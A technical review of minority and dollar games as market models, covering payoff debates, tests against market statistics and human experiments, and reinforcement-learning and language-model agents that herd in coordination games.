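Challet objects to the dollar game because its payoff resembles the holding term alone, without the costs of entry and exit. The payoff would be realistic only if traders knew their own impact in advance, reacted almost instantly in a quiet market, or held their positions for a very long time. He also objects that dollar players can't explicitly close a position.

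The criticism about entry costs does not apply to a trade that lasts one round. If u = t+1, the holding term aA(t) cancels the entry term, so the profit is aA(t+1), which is the dollar payoff.

The criticism about closing is stronger. Suppose an agent has bought, and the other agents' orders in the next round add up to +10. If it sells to close its trade, the imbalance is +9 and it earns 9 points, whereas if it buys again, as a dollar player may, the imbalance is +11 and it receives a credit of 11. The difference is small for one agent, but if everyone closed at the same time, the imbalance would change sign and the apparent gains would become losses.

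The profit aA(t+1) also fits both sides' descriptions, because it is a delayed majority payoff for the purchase and a minority payoff for the sale that closes the position. For traders who reverse their position every round, the two sides therefore disagree only about whether to assign the points to the purchase or the sale.

For agents that trade in every round, Challet's conclusion that the minority payoff is the only consistent one holds only if each order closes the previous one, which the standard minority game doesn't require. Andersen and Sornette's simulation of minority players' wealth showed that the minority score doesn't measure profit for agents that keep their positions. Still, Challet is right that a gain becomes real only when the trader closes the position, and that closing it affects the price.

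*Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents* accepts much of the criticism. It calls the minority game a rather crude approximation, because the payoff of a single transaction means little until a second transaction completes the trade.

### Trades that last one round

Dollar players evaluate their orders as if they had closed them, without closing them. Ferreira and Marsili made them close every position after one round, so an agent follows its best strategy in one round and takes the opposite action in the next. If all agents start their trades in the same round, then A(t+1) = −A(t), and the dollar payoff a_i(t)A(t+1) becomes the minority payoff −a_i(t)A(t).

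The result is less obvious if half of the agents open positions in even rounds and the other half in odd rounds. Let B(t) be the sum of the opening orders in round t. Since the other half is closing its positions,

A(t) = B(t) − B(t−1)

Every group of opening orders is therefore followed one round later by an equal group of closing orders with the opposite sign. If opening orders in successive rounds are unrelated, the correlation between successive imbalances is −1/2. On average, half of each price change then reverses in the next round. Marsili's traders would choose the minority payoff in this situation.

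In simulations with two strategies per agent, dollar players on their own now behaved much like minority players. Their volatility followed a similar curve, though with larger fluctuations at small α, and they kept switching strategies instead of freezing. The main difference was that, with real histories, the predictability H vanished below α ≈ 0.4 for minority players but not for dollar players. With random histories, H was the same in both games.

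Ferreira and Marsili then mixed dollar players with an equal number of minority or majority players. The mixed population behaved like whichever type the dollar players had joined. With minority players, volatility fell as α decreased to 0.1, the lowest value tested, and the dollar players made the minority players switch strategies less often. With majority players, volatility rose as α decreased, and the dollar players froze on one strategy.

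When an individual dollar player and a minority player held the same two strategies, they tended to use different ones. The comparison with majority players is less clear. The paper's text describes the two types' choices as more or less uncorrelated, but a figure caption calls the dollar players imitative.

These results depend on the very short holding time. If every agent held its position for K rounds, the imbalance would be B(t) − B(t−K), and the reversal would come K rounds later. Successive price changes could then be uncorrelated, and an agent that looked only one round ahead would have no reason to prefer the minority payoff.

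### Waiting for a pattern

In Challet's pattern game, agents choose when to enter and leave the market. Each agent recognises a few market patterns, such as two moving averages of the price crossing, and does nothing until one of them appears. In the simplest version, it knows two patterns and tracks the average price change between them. If trading on this change would gain at least ε per round on average, the agent opens a position at the first pattern and closes it at the second.

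If ε = 0, a small initial price move can grow into a bubble, as in the dollar game. Each agent can hold only one unit, so the price stops rising once everyone has bought. It then stays there forever because nobody wants to sell.

If ε is positive, the bubble eventually ends. The total rise is at most N, so the average gain per round keeps shrinking while the price stands still, and it falls below ε after about N/ε rounds. With 1,000 agents and ε = 0.01, this takes about 100,000 rounds. The estimate holds only for small ε and for agents that judge their trades fairly accurately. Naive agents evaluate the trades they did not make at the prices they saw rather than the prices they would have got. They take longer to leave because they mistake fluctuations they caused for opportunities.

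Eventually all agents stop trading because there is no lasting profit to find. To keep these speculators in the market, Challet added producers, who trade for reasons other than speculation and place the same orders whenever a given pattern appears. Speculators can exploit these orders only if some patterns tend to follow others, rather than appearing in random order.

As more speculators enter, they first reduce volatility and the remaining predictability. Once they outnumber the possible pairs of patterns, many of them open and close the same trades together. Volatility then rises again, and at about the same point their average gain becomes negative. This resembles the crowding in the minority game at small α, even though nobody here receives a minority payoff.

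Challet therefore proposes that the two actions in the minority game could stand for exploiting a predictable price move or leaving it alone. A(t) would then measure whether too many or too few agents exploit the move, and reversals in A(t) would not imply that prices reverse. This reading avoids Andersen and Sornette's objection, but the game no longer specifies how the price moves.

### Flexible holding times and the price rule

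In *Development of an agent-based speculation game for higher reproducibility* (2019), Katahira, Chen and colleagues kept the fixed strategy tables but let holding times vary. Each table prescribes buying, selling or doing nothing for each history. An agent that has bought ignores further buy signals until its strategy prescribes selling, and a strategy's score changes only when a trade closes. Wealthier agents place larger orders, but every agent must close a position with the same quantity it opened.

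Prices in this Speculation Game stay too close to where they started. *An extended Speculation Game for the recovery of Hurst exponent* (2019) reports a Hurst exponent of about 0.089. This exponent describes how quickly typical price moves grow with time, and is 0.5 for a random walk. Over a period 100 times as long, a random walk typically moves 10 times as far, while a price with an exponent of 0.089 moves only about 1.5 times as far.

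The price rule explains much of this. Katahira and colleagues make the price change proportional to net orders, so a purchase and the equal sale that closes it move the price by the same amount in opposite directions. Completed trades therefore have no lasting effect on the price, which can differ from its starting value only because of open positions. The pattern game without producers has the same property, as do Ferreira and Marsili's two-step trades if prices follow the linear rule. So some of the reversal in these models comes from assuming that every order has the same impact, not just from making agents close their trades.

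Challet argues in *The demise of constant price impact functions* that this assumption leads to paradoxes once agents open, hold and close positions, and that impact in real markets is not constant. The entry-holding-exit formula has the same problem because it uses the same linear price rule. The profit still depends only on the prices at which the two orders fill, but the entry and exit terms need not be proportional to the imbalance.

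The Speculation Game also avoids the question of real profit, because its agents calculate their gains from a simplified price. This price moves by zero, one or two steps per round, depending on the direction and rough size of the market move. Katahira and colleagues acknowledge that no agent could make a profit if strategies were scored at the actual market price.

### A market game with minority behaviour

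Li and Savit's market game produces minority behaviour without a minority payoff or a rule that forces agents to close their trades. Strategies earn points from a delayed majority payoff, as in the dollar game. On its own, this payoff would keep most agents on the same side permanently. Li and Savit prevent this by giving each agent a fixed estimate of the asset's value. An agent ignores a buy signal if the price is above this estimate and a sell signal if the price is below it.

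The effect depends on how closely these values are spaced. Let d be the number of agents per unit of log price. With 101 agents, λ = 100 and d = 130, their values range from about 68 to 147 if the starting price is 100. An imbalance of +11 then raises the price to about 112, which takes it past the values of about 14 agents. Before the rise, these agents could buy but not sell, and now they can sell but not buy. If half of them have buy signals and half have sell signals, the market loses 7 buyers and gains 7 sellers, so the next imbalance is about 11 − 14 = −3. In general,

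A(t+1) ≈ A(t)(1 − d/λ)

The price is therefore more likely to fall after a rise, and to rise after a fall. If a rise is followed by a fall, the delayed majority payoff rewards strategies that prescribed selling during the rise, when sellers were in the minority.

Li and Savit also counted the signals that agents did not act on. With a memory of 8 rounds, the payoff rewarded the less common signal most often when d/λ was about 1.3, where it did so in roughly 78% of rounds. The volatility had a minimum similar to that of the ordinary minority game.

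This behaviour appears only for d/λ below 2 and memories longer than about 6 rounds. With shorter memories, most agents can get stuck with strategies that favour the same action, which keeps the price well above or below the middle of their values. If d/λ exceeds 2, each reversal is larger than the move before it, and the price swings between extremes. Li and Savit consider this case unrealistic because real traders would revise their opinions of the asset's value.

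The agents as a group also lose money to the market maker, and they keep trading even when their wealth is negative. The game therefore shows how a delayed majority payoff can produce minority behaviour, but not how traders could afford to continue behaving that way.

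## Tests against market prices and human players

Prices in many markets share statistical regularities that economists call stylised facts. Modellers usually check for these first, because a simulated market that does not produce them lacks something that real markets have in common.

Large price moves are far more common in real markets than they would be under a normal curve. If daily returns followed a normal curve, a move of more than five standard deviations would occur about once in 7,000 years. In real data, the probability of a move falls roughly as a power of its size, with an exponent that Katahira and colleagues put between 2 and 5 for most data sets. With an exponent of 3, a move twice as large is still one-eighth as likely.

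Volatile periods also cluster. After a large move, another large move is likely, but it may go in either direction. In liquid markets, the correlation between successive returns disappears within about 20 minutes, while the correlation between their sizes fades much more slowly.

### Producers and the option not to trade

The basic minority game needs two additions to reproduce these regularities. Challet and colleagues justify both by asking why anyone would play. The agents lose on average, so they would leave if they could, and speculators stay only if someone else brings money into the market.

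Producers, like those in Challet's pattern game, can fill this role. They use the market for ordinary business, such as hedging or financing. In the minority game, each producer has only one strategy, so its orders are predictable and speculators can exploit them.

A producer that takes action a after history μ earns −a⟨A|μ⟩ on average when that history occurs. If speculators have removed all predictability, ⟨A|μ⟩ is zero for every history. Producers then break even, and the speculators bear the group's entire loss.

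In *Modeling Market Mechanism with Minority Game*, Challet, Marsili and Zhang ran simulations with 641 speculators and 256 histories. As they added producers, the speculators' losses shrank while the producers continued to break even. Beyond a critical number of producers, the speculators could no longer remove all the predictability, and the producers began to lose. Challet, Marsili and Zhang argue that producers accept such losses because they earn more from their business outside the market.

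The second addition lets speculators stay out of the market. Challet and colleagues point out that an agent loses every time it enters if its rule is to trade only when at least one of its strategies has a positive score. Suppose its best strategy's score rises from −1 to +1 while the agent is watching. The agent enters, and leaves when the score is back at −1. It wasn't trading while the score rose, so the 2 points gained were only virtual and it is left with a real loss of 2 points. Even without producers, about three quarters of the speculators stay in the market under this rule if there are enough speculators.

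Challet and colleagues therefore require the best score to exceed a benchmark that rises by ε/2^m per round. The parameter ε partly represents the interest on a safe account. To remain in the market for long, an agent now has to earn real points about as fast as the benchmark rises.

When the game includes this benchmark, producers, and enough speculators per history, volatile periods cluster, and both returns and trading volumes have power-law tails. If only producers trade, the price follows a random walk.

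The match appears when speculators have removed nearly all the predictability that producers create, as happens near the critical point, probably because no strategy then has a lasting advantage. Scores fluctuate around the benchmark, so many agents are close to entering or leaving, and a small change in scores can make many of them do so. Since scores change gradually, the number of active traders does too, which makes volatile periods last. When a lot of predictability remains, owners of good strategies have no reason to leave.

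According to Yeung and Zhang, these versions of the game led to the conjecture that financial markets are a critical phenomenon. The model suggests how a market could reach a critical state without outside adjustment. Speculators keep entering as long as they find something to exploit, and their trading removes it.

Challet and colleagues found that all the regularities disappear if enough speculators allow for their own impact when calculating their scores. The model therefore produces realistic prices only if a large share of speculators ignore their own impact, which is the same error that causes excess volatility in the basic game.

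### Why matching the regularities is weak evidence

Many models with different assumptions produce heavy tails and clustered volatility. Katahira and colleagues list several, including models adapted from the physics of magnets, in which traders follow fixed rules and learn nothing. Econometricians also use formulas that generate clustered volatility without representing any traders. We therefore can't tell from a match with these two regularities which payoff real traders respond to, or even whether they learn.

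One response is to test a model against more regularities at once. Katahira and colleagues did this with their Speculation Game, in which agents earn points only when they close a trade. The game reproduced 10 of the 11 regularities they checked with a single choice of parameters, and they believed no earlier model had done so. They used 1,000 agents with two strategies each and a memory of five rounds, and averaged most results over 100 runs of 50,000 rounds.

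In these simulations, the exponent of the tails was about 3.8. Trading volume rose with volatility, and falling prices tended to precede more volatile periods, as they do in stock markets. Unlike stock prices, the simulated prices did not tend to fall faster than they rose. Katahira and colleagues attribute this to the agents' rules, which treat rises and falls alike, whereas people often react more strongly to losses.

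The count of 10 is generous, however, because it includes the absence of correlation between returns, and in the game this correlation remained detectable for 13 rounds. Katahira and colleagues report that the correlation between the sizes of returns fell by about 0.6% per round, and compare this with daily rates of 0.5% for gold and 0.7% for IBM shares. If a round represents a day, the correlation between the returns themselves lasted nearly three weeks of trading, when it should have vanished almost at once.

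The Speculation Game also strengthens the original objection, because similar price statistics can arise with or without herding, in which many agents trade the same way at once. Katahira and colleagues attribute the heavy tails in earlier minority games to herding. In their own game, the numbers of buyers and sellers stayed almost balanced, so its large price moves must come mainly from differences in order size, which depends on an agent's wealth.

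### Fitting the games to the Nasdaq

Predicting real prices is a harder test. Researchers had already tried to reconstruct a simulated minority game from its output alone, with some success. Wiesinger and colleagues applied the same idea to the Nasdaq Composite, an index of US shares, as follows:

1. Take the daily returns from a window of, for example, 25 days.
2. Create many artificial markets that differ only in the strategies their agents hold. The agents respond to the real history of the index and may stay out of the market.
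3. Select the markets whose returns most resemble the real ones, combine their strategies, make a few random changes and repeat. This procedure, modelled on natural selection, is called a genetic algorithm.
4. Use the best market to predict whether the index will rise or fall the next day.

They ran the search ten times for each day and each of five games, then moved the window forward. The table gives the share of correct predictions. The p-value in brackets is the share of 1,000 coin-tossing forecasters that did better.

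| Game | All 606 predictions | 202 in trending periods | 404 in other periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 55% (0.01) | 57% (0.02) | 53% (0.07) |
| Delayed minority | 54% (0.02) | 58% (0.01) | 52% (0.15) |
| Majority | 57% (0.00) | 66% (0.00) | 53% (0.13) |
| Dollar | 57% (0.00) | 67% (0.00) | 52% (0.24) |
| Half minority, half majority agents | 56% (0.00) | 67% (0.00) | 51% (0.33) |

All five games beat coin tossing overall, but most of their success came from the trending periods. Wiesinger and colleagues define these as periods when the index moved in one direction on at least two days out of three. Anyone who bet on that direction every day would have been right at least 67% of the time, which is as good as the best game. Coin tossing is therefore too easy a benchmark here, and a fairer test would compare the games with a simple rule that predicts the more common direction of the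 previous 25 days.

Wiesinger and colleagues describe their procedure as a good way to detect trends. Outside the trending periods, no game predicted significantly better than coin tossing at the 5% level. The periods they chose also overlap by almost eight weeks in spring 1984, so some days count as both trending and non-trending. They scored only the direction of each price move, so the success rates do not show whether anyone could have made money after trading costs.

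In trending periods, the majority and dollar games did better than the two minority games, as one would expect. Wiesinger and colleagues were more surprised that the minority games also beat coin tossing in these periods. They suggest that trends contain regular corrections, which a minority payoff can capture.

The method's flexibility is another possible explanation. Even a small game of 11 agents with two strategies each and a memory of three rounds has 176 table entries that the search can adjust to fit 25 returns. The search can select tables that mostly prescribe buying, and agents with such tables will follow a rising market under any payoff. A good fit is therefore weak evidence of what the traders were rewarded for.

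### People in minority games

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoff, so researchers don't have to infer it from prices. Bottazzi and Devetag (2002), in *Coordination and Self-Organization in Minority Games*, had fixed groups of five people play the minority game for 100 rounds. Players on the smaller side received a fixed reward.

The benchmark is five players who choose sides by tossing coins. They split three to two in 62.5% of rounds, split four to one in 31.25%, and all choose the same side in 6.25%. Each player wins 31.25% of rounds on average. If the group always split three to two, the average would be 40%.

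Bottazzi and Devetag varied how many past outcomes players saw and whether players learned only which side had won or also how everyone had chosen. In every version, the groups did better on average than coin tossers. Seeing everyone's choices did not help significantly.

Many players repeated their last choice more often than they would have by tossing a coin, especially when they had full information. This may have helped them coordinate, because once five players have split three to two, the split lasts as long as nobody switches. Simulated agents, by contrast, create large imbalances by switching together. The later *Competition and Coordination in Experimental Minority Games* (2007) reports that players' choices depended on earlier ones, and that how far back this dependence went seemed to vary with how easily players could see the game's history.

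Devetag and colleagues (2014), in *The Minority Game Unpacked*, studied how people reach their decisions in a three-player game. Each player was a team of three people, and the researchers recorded the teams as they discussed their choices and voted on them. The teams did not choose at random. Their choices fitted reinforcement learning, in which players repeat actions that have paid off, better than models in which players forecast what the others will do. Teams that reasoned about other teams' beliefs tended to earn more.

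This finding raises doubts about whether virtual scores describe how people learn. In simple reinforcement learning, an action earns credit only when the player takes it, so a player never overrates an unused action by ignoring how taking it would have changed the outcome. But each player's effect on the outcome is much easier to notice in a game with only three players than in a large market.

Researchers can seldom infer a player's rule from choices alone, because many rules would produce the same sequence. Linde, Sonnemans and Tuinstra (2014), in *Strategies and evolution in the minority game*, therefore asked students to write their strategies as programs. Between 32 and 42 students submitted a program in each of five weekly rounds. Each program gave the probability of changing sides, based on what had happened in the last five periods. A computer then ran a 100-period game for every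 possible group of five programs. Between rounds, students could test new programs against those from the previous week.

The programs split three to two in 62% to 66% of periods, hardly more often than players tossing coins would, and this share did not rise steadily over the five weeks. Individual results varied much more, and in the last week the worst program won 19 times per 100 periods while the best won 43. In four of the five weeks, programs that changed sides less often tended to win more. One program that earned prizes three times changed sides only after losing four times in a row.

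The program that won in the last week switched sides only after a win. This worked well against the other students' programs, but it would fail in a game among five copies of the program. After the first period, the winners would join the losers on the other side, and all five would then stay there and lose every period.

Linde and colleagues also simulated an evolutionary competition in which successful strategies spread. The surviving strategies coordinated much better than the original programs. Selection also improved coordination in the simulations that replaced the worst-performing agents, which suggests that coordination depends more on which strategies survive than on how cleverly each one is designed.

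### Decoupling

Human groups behave very differently under the dollar payoff. To study how people start to act alike, researchers have used decoupled strategies, whose action two rounds ahead does not depend on the next outcome. Roszczynska, Nowak and colleagues (2008), in *Detecting speculative bubbles created in experiments via decoupling in agent based models*, show that a strategy that sells only after 01 is decoupled after two of the four histories:

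| Current history | If the price falls next | If the price rises next | Decoupled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00, buy | 01, sell | No |
| 01 | 10, buy | 11, buy | Yes |
| 10 | 00, buy | 01, sell | No |
| 11 | 10, buy | 11, buy | Yes |

Decoupling is common, because the two rows that can come next in a random strategy table prescribe the same action half the time. Usually, though, about as many decoupled strategies buy as sell, so they cancel out. The later price move is certain only if one side leads by more than half the population, which means by at least six in a group of 11.

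People do not use such tables, but Roszczynska-Kurasinska and colleagues argue that people can reason in a similar way. An investor convinced that the market is rising may treat another rise as confirmation and a fall as a brief correction, and buy in either case.

### People in dollar games

Roszczynska-Kurasinska and colleagues tested the dollar game at the University of Warsaw with eight groups of 11 humanities students who had no trading experience. Players saw the last three or six price moves, their own last decision and their profits. As in the basic dollar game, they could buy or sell another unit in every round.

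Seven of the eight groups ended up moving the price steadily in one direction, six upwards and one downwards. The eighth did so only for short periods. Its players seemed to expect prices to return to their average, so they sold after five or six rises in a row and bought after two or three falls. An earlier report by Roszczynska and colleagues described seven groups, six of which synchronised. Both reports describe one exceptional group and give the same prediction rate for it, so they probably cover many of the same sessions and should not count as independent evidence.

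These results match the simulated dollar game, but they do not show that people are prone to irrational bubbles, because buying together was the outcome that paid the students best. Each student received a small fee plus 1% of their profit in the game, and a negative total cost them nothing. When everyone bought, everyone earned more, at the experimenters' expense.

To test whether decoupling could predict this, the researchers gave the students' price history to simulated dollar agents with randomly drawn strategies and counted how many of the strategies in use were decoupled in each direction. In the 2008 analysis, the bubble's start estimated from this measure was within three rounds of the actual start in five of six cases. Short runs of rises or falls did not cause false alarms. However, one bubble formed without much decoupling, and decoupling often peaked only after the trend had begun.

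The group that never settled into a trend is a harder test, because betting on a trend would not work there. When at least 98% of the simulated games showed decoupling, the method correctly predicted 87% of price moves two rounds ahead. This result is impressive but comes from a single group.

Roszczynska-Kurasinska and colleagues also tested whether players in a bubble ignored contrary information. In four groups, after at least 15 moves in the same direction, they showed players a false move in the opposite direction. In two of these groups, most simulated agents were decoupled beforehand, and the players carried on as predicted. In the other two, too few agents were decoupled to make a prediction. The players who carried on may still have been paying attention, since one contrary move after 15 or more is a weak reason to abandon a profitable choice.

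In *Heuristics in experiments with infinitely large strategy spaces*, Andersen and de Peretti (2020) applied the method to a more realistic market. They ran ten experiments in Paris, each with ten students and 60 periods of 15 seconds. Participants read real financial news, selected to be neutral overall, and could buy, sell or do nothing. The students knew that the starting price of 5 euros correctly reflected the asset's expected dividends.

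Andersen and de Peretti made a prediction whenever the shares of strategies decoupled towards buying and towards selling differed by more than 0.2:

| Experiment | Predictions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 100% |
| 2 | 27 | 70% |
| 3 | 23 | 57% |
| 4 | 20 | 65% |
| 6 | 8 | 63% |
| 7 and 8 | 1 each | one wrong, one right |
| 5, 9 and 10 | 0 | – |

The perfect score in experiment 1 is less impressive because a clear bubble formed there, and a simple bet on the trend would also have done well. Without experiment 1, about 64% of the remaining 80 predictions were correct. That is better than chance, but weaker trends in some of these experiments could account for part of the difference. The method gave no usable predictions in half of the experiments.

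Only one of the ten Paris markets produced a large bubble, compared with seven steady trends in eight groups in Warsaw. The method of payment may be one reason. In Paris, the students with gains shared a fixed 200 euros in proportion to those gains, so a bubble in which all ten gained equally would have paid them 20 euros each, however high the price went. In Warsaw, everyone who joined a bubble earned more the longer it lasted. The Paris students also had news, a known fundamental value and the option not to trade, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of payment.

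## Machine learners and language models as players

The agents described so far choose among a few fixed tables drawn at random. A modern learning program can build its own rule from experience, and a language model starts with habits from its training. Researchers have tested both in the minority game and related games. Reinforcement learners can divide almost perfectly between the choices because they come to behave differently from one another, but copies of one language model often fail to divide this well.

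### Reinforcement learners

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal coordination of resources*, replaced the strategy tables with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. Each of 101 agents keeps an estimate of each action's value in each situation. The situation is the number of agents that chose a given side in the last round. A win earns 1 point and a loss earns nothing. After each round, the agent updates its estimate for the action it took, moving it a tenth of the way towards the points it earned plus 0.9 times the value it expects from the next situation.

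Only the action taken earns credit, so these learners avoid the error in virtual scores.

The agents choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(estimate/T). The temperature T, which plays the role of 1/β in the earlier choice rule, sets how much they explore. The results depend strongly on T:

| Temperature T | Outcome | Volatility σ²/N |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Often a repeating cycle of uneven splits | About 1 |
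| 0.012 to 0.24 | A 50–51 split in every run | About 0.01 |
| Moderately above 0.24 | Large irregular swings | Rises above 1 |
| Above about 5 | Nearly random choices | About 1 |

Zheng and colleagues count the agents on one side instead of the imbalance, so the volatilities here are four times theirs.

Without exploration, about 30% of runs still reached the 50–51 split. The others got stuck in cycles because an agent that had once won in some situation kept repeating the same action there. A little exploration breaks these cycles without disrupting the 50–51 split.

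In that split, 50 agents always choose one side, 50 always choose the other, and one keeps switching. The switching agent loses every round because its side always has 51 members, while the others win half the time. This is one of the equilibria with a single randomising agent that Kets and Voorneveld described. Its volatility of 1/N is the lowest possible.

The result also held for 1,001 agents, but it depends on what the agents observe and how they learn. Zheng and colleagues report that earlier Q-learners, which considered only their own last action, kept fluctuating widely. Agents that gave too much weight to the latest result and too little to future rewards did worse than agents that chose by coin toss.

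Multiplicative weights is a learning rule that multiplies each action's weight by a factor that grows with the action's payoff. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) cites research showing that learners using this rule can miss the equilibrium or even behave chaotically in congestion games, the class that includes the minority game. The rule closely resembles choosing actions with probabilities proportional to exp(β × score), which made minority players overshoot when β was large.

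### Learners among table-following agents

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Reinforcement Learning Synergy in Resource Allocation*, mixed Q-learners with table-following agents. All 301 agents saw the same history of the last three rounds. Each table-following agent had two strategies.

Q-learners on their own produced less volatility than coin tossers. Adding table-following agents reduced the volatility further until they made up about 73% of the population, beyond which it jumped.

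The improvement is surprising because 301 table-following agents with only eight histories would crowd badly on their own. Most of the learners settled into two groups of about equal size that stayed on opposite sides. A third group tended to move against the table-following agents and cancelled part of their swings. Above 73%, too few learners remained to cancel these swings. The third group earned less than the other learners, although its behaviour helped the whole population.

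Zhang and colleagues call this behaviour a "momentum strategy", because the third group favours a side that has won several rounds in a row. The name is misleading if the two sides stand for buying and selling. In a minority game, buying wins when most agents sell and the price falls. These learners would therefore buy after a series of falls, whereas momentum traders buy after rises.

Agents can also divide evenly without learning if they switch sides at random with the right probability. Vemula and Biswas (2025) describe such a rule in *Efficient strategy for Parallel Minority Games*. Suppose 60 of 101 agents are on one side. Nine of them need to move to produce a 51–50 split, so each of the 60 switches with probability 9/60. Chance typically leaves an error of about three agents. Each round cuts the error to roughly its square root, so even a large population needs only a few rounds.

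This rule requires agents to know the size of the crowd, not just which side won. Agents also stop switching sides once the split is even, so the same agents win every time.

### Copies of one model in a minority game

Copies of a language model have no random draw of strategies to make them different. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, tested how much the advantage of using a stronger model depends on how many competitors also use it. Each of their 11 agents ran either Gemini 3.1 Pro, the stronger model, or the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

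Every agent received the same prompt, which explained the game and listed the winning sides of the last three rounds, the agent's own choices and payoffs in those rounds, and its total score. The prompt did not identify the models used by the other agents. A win earned +1 and a loss −1. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and Chong and colleagues analysed the last 50.

They first calculated when the stronger model should lose its advantage. Suppose that after a given history, each weak agent chooses one side with probability ½ + ε, so its average action is 2ε towards that side. A strong agent that expects this chooses the opposite side with probability q, so its average action is 2q − 1 in the other direction. If a share f of the agents is strong, the average imbalance per agent, measured towards the side that the weak agents favour, is

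2ε(1 − f) − (2q − 1)f

When this is positive, the weak agents' favoured side is usually the larger one, and opposing it pays. When it is negative, the strong agents have themselves made the opposite side the larger one. The two effects balance at

f* = 2ε/(2ε + 2q − 1)

Chong and colleagues estimated ε = 0.039 from a population of weak agents and q = 0.737 from runs with a single strong agent. This gives f* = 0.078/(0.078 + 0.474) ≈ 0.14, or about 1.6 of 11 agents. A single strong agent should therefore have an advantage, but that advantage should nearly vanish when there are two.

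What happens beyond f* depends on whether the strong agents allow for one another. If they all keep opposing the weak agents, they herd and lose. If they instead spread over both sides in the best possible way, they keep an advantage. The table compares the measured difference in payoff per round, strong minus weak, with what each kind of behaviour would produce among 11 agents:

| Strong agents | Measured | Herding | Best possible spread | Shared rule that ignores the weak agents |
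|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.01 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 | −0.11 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 | −0.28 |

The measured values are close to what herding would produce and far from what the best possible spread would produce. With six strong agents, each lost 0.46 points per round on average, while the weak ones lost 0.13.

When all 11 agents used the stronger model, they lost 0.40 per round. Coin tossers would lose 0.246, the probability that the other ten agents split evenly. A population of weak agents lost 0.26, about the same as coin tossers. Bottazzi and Devetag's groups of five people did better than coin tossers.

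The last column of the table limits the conclusions that the experiment supports about the cause. Strong agents that share a rule unrelated to the weak agents' behaviour would also lose, because six agents who act alike are a majority of 11 whichever side they choose. Herding and an unrelated rule differ most in their predictions for a single strong agent. Its measured advantage of 0.11 fits the herding calculation better, but the standard error is 0.13, so the data cannot rule out an advantage of zero. The strong agents opposed the side that the weak agents favoured in 54% of cases, compared with the 60% expected from herding and the 50% expected from an unrelated rule.

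The evidence for correlated choices is better. In the mixed populations, the correlation between two strong agents' actions was between 0.22 and 0.25, whereas the weak agents' actions were almost uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.25, two strong agents chose the same side about 62% of the time. The correlation was lower in the all-strong population, at 0.16, but it affected more pairs of agents.

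If each action averages zero and every pair has correlation ρ, the volatility is

σ²/N = 1 + (N − 1)ρ

For 11 agents and ρ = 0.16, this gives 2.6, which matches the measured 2.59. For 101 agents with the same correlation, it would give 17, but nobody has measured whether the correlation stays the same in a larger population.

The information ratio α does not predict this crowding. With eight histories and 11 agents, α is about 0.73, and at that ratio agents with randomly drawn tables have a volatility below 1. Those agents benefit from holding different tables. Copies of one model may behave more like agents who drew the same table, although the experiment did not test this directly.

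All of these results come from one pair of models and one prompt, with one to three runs for each combination. The predicted threshold has a 95% range of 0.07 to 0.25, and the weak agents' tendency to favour one side was barely detectable. Chong and colleagues did not test copies of a third model of intermediate strength, which would have helped separate the effect of sharing a model from that of using a stronger one.

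Simpler agents had already shown this general pattern. In Satinover and Sornette's minority game, playing the strategy that had recently performed worst helped only while few agents did it.

### Why private random numbers did not help

If the agents lose because they reason similarly, randomness might prevent the losses. Chong and colleagues gave each agent a private random number between 0 and 1 every round and told the agents they could use or ignore it. The correlation between strong agents fell from 0.24 to 0.01 with two strong agents and from 0.25 to 0.09 with six, but stayed at about 0.21 with three.

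The stronger model still had no clear advantage. The differences in payoff were −0.04, −0.04, +0.03 and −0.24 with one, two, three and six strong agents. The apparent advantage of a single strong agent disappeared with the random numbers. The smaller loss with six strong agents comes from only one run.

The threshold formula shows how much randomness the strong agents would need. If each replaces its choice with a coin toss in a share r of rounds, its average action shrinks from 2q − 1 to (1 − r)(2q − 1). The weak agents' favoured side then remains the larger one only if

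r > 1 − 2ε(1 − f)/[(2q − 1)f]

With the estimated ε and q, the strong agents would have to toss coins in about 26% of rounds if there are two of them, 56% if there are three and 86% if there are six. The formula applies to large populations, so these figures are rough for a group of 11.

The agents appear to have used the numbers much less. A simple way to use the number as a coin flip is to choose side A when it is below one half. The strong agents' choices matched this rule 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, which suggests that about a sixth of their choices followed it. The weak agents' choices matched it only 52% of the time, although they mentioned the number in 88% of their explanations.

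Even correct use of the numbers would have limited value. As the strong agents' share grows, they have to randomise more often to avoid losing, and their model's ability to predict the weak agents matters less. If nearly everyone uses the stronger model, its users have to ignore almost all of its advice to avoid losing.

### Language models in the El Farol problem

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) tested small groups of language models in a version of the El Farol problem. When they compared model sizes, four agents each chose whether to go to a bar with room for two. An agent earned +1 for going when the bar was not overcrowded or for staying home when it was, and −1 otherwise.

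The bar was overcrowded in 53.8% of rounds with smaller models and 72.5% with larger ones, compared with 31.25% for coin tossers. Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable agents can make a shared system less safe.

Coin tossing is a demanding benchmark here, however, because the payoffs favour going. An agent that goes wins if at most one of the other three goes, while an agent that stays home wins only if all three go. If all four go with the same probability, the two choices are equally likely to win when that probability is about 0.65, and the bar is then overcrowded in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models' results were therefore close to what self-interested players would produce in equilibrium, and only the larger models did clearly worse.

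The difference between smaller and larger models is also uncertain. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that their runs varied in personality instructions and in how much randomness they added to the agents' choices. The instructions had a large effect. With three agents and room for one, which has the same payoffs as a three-player minority game, they obtained these results with larger models:

| Instruction to all three agents | Overcrowded rounds |
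|---|---|
| Be cautious and avoid crowds | 25% |
| Do the opposite of most people | 70% |
| Expect recent patterns to continue | 81% |
| Be optimistic | 89% |
| Coin tossing, for comparison | 50% |

Telling every agent to be contrarian did not make the agents differ from one another.

Another reported result conflicts with the 72.5%. An overcrowded round requires at least three of the four agents, so the average agent must have contributed to overcrowding in at least 54% of rounds. Yet Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents from the runs with four larger models in a group of 42 agents whose average contribution was only 21%. These 19 agents alone would bring the group's average to about 24%, so the two figures cannot both be correct if they describe the same runs.

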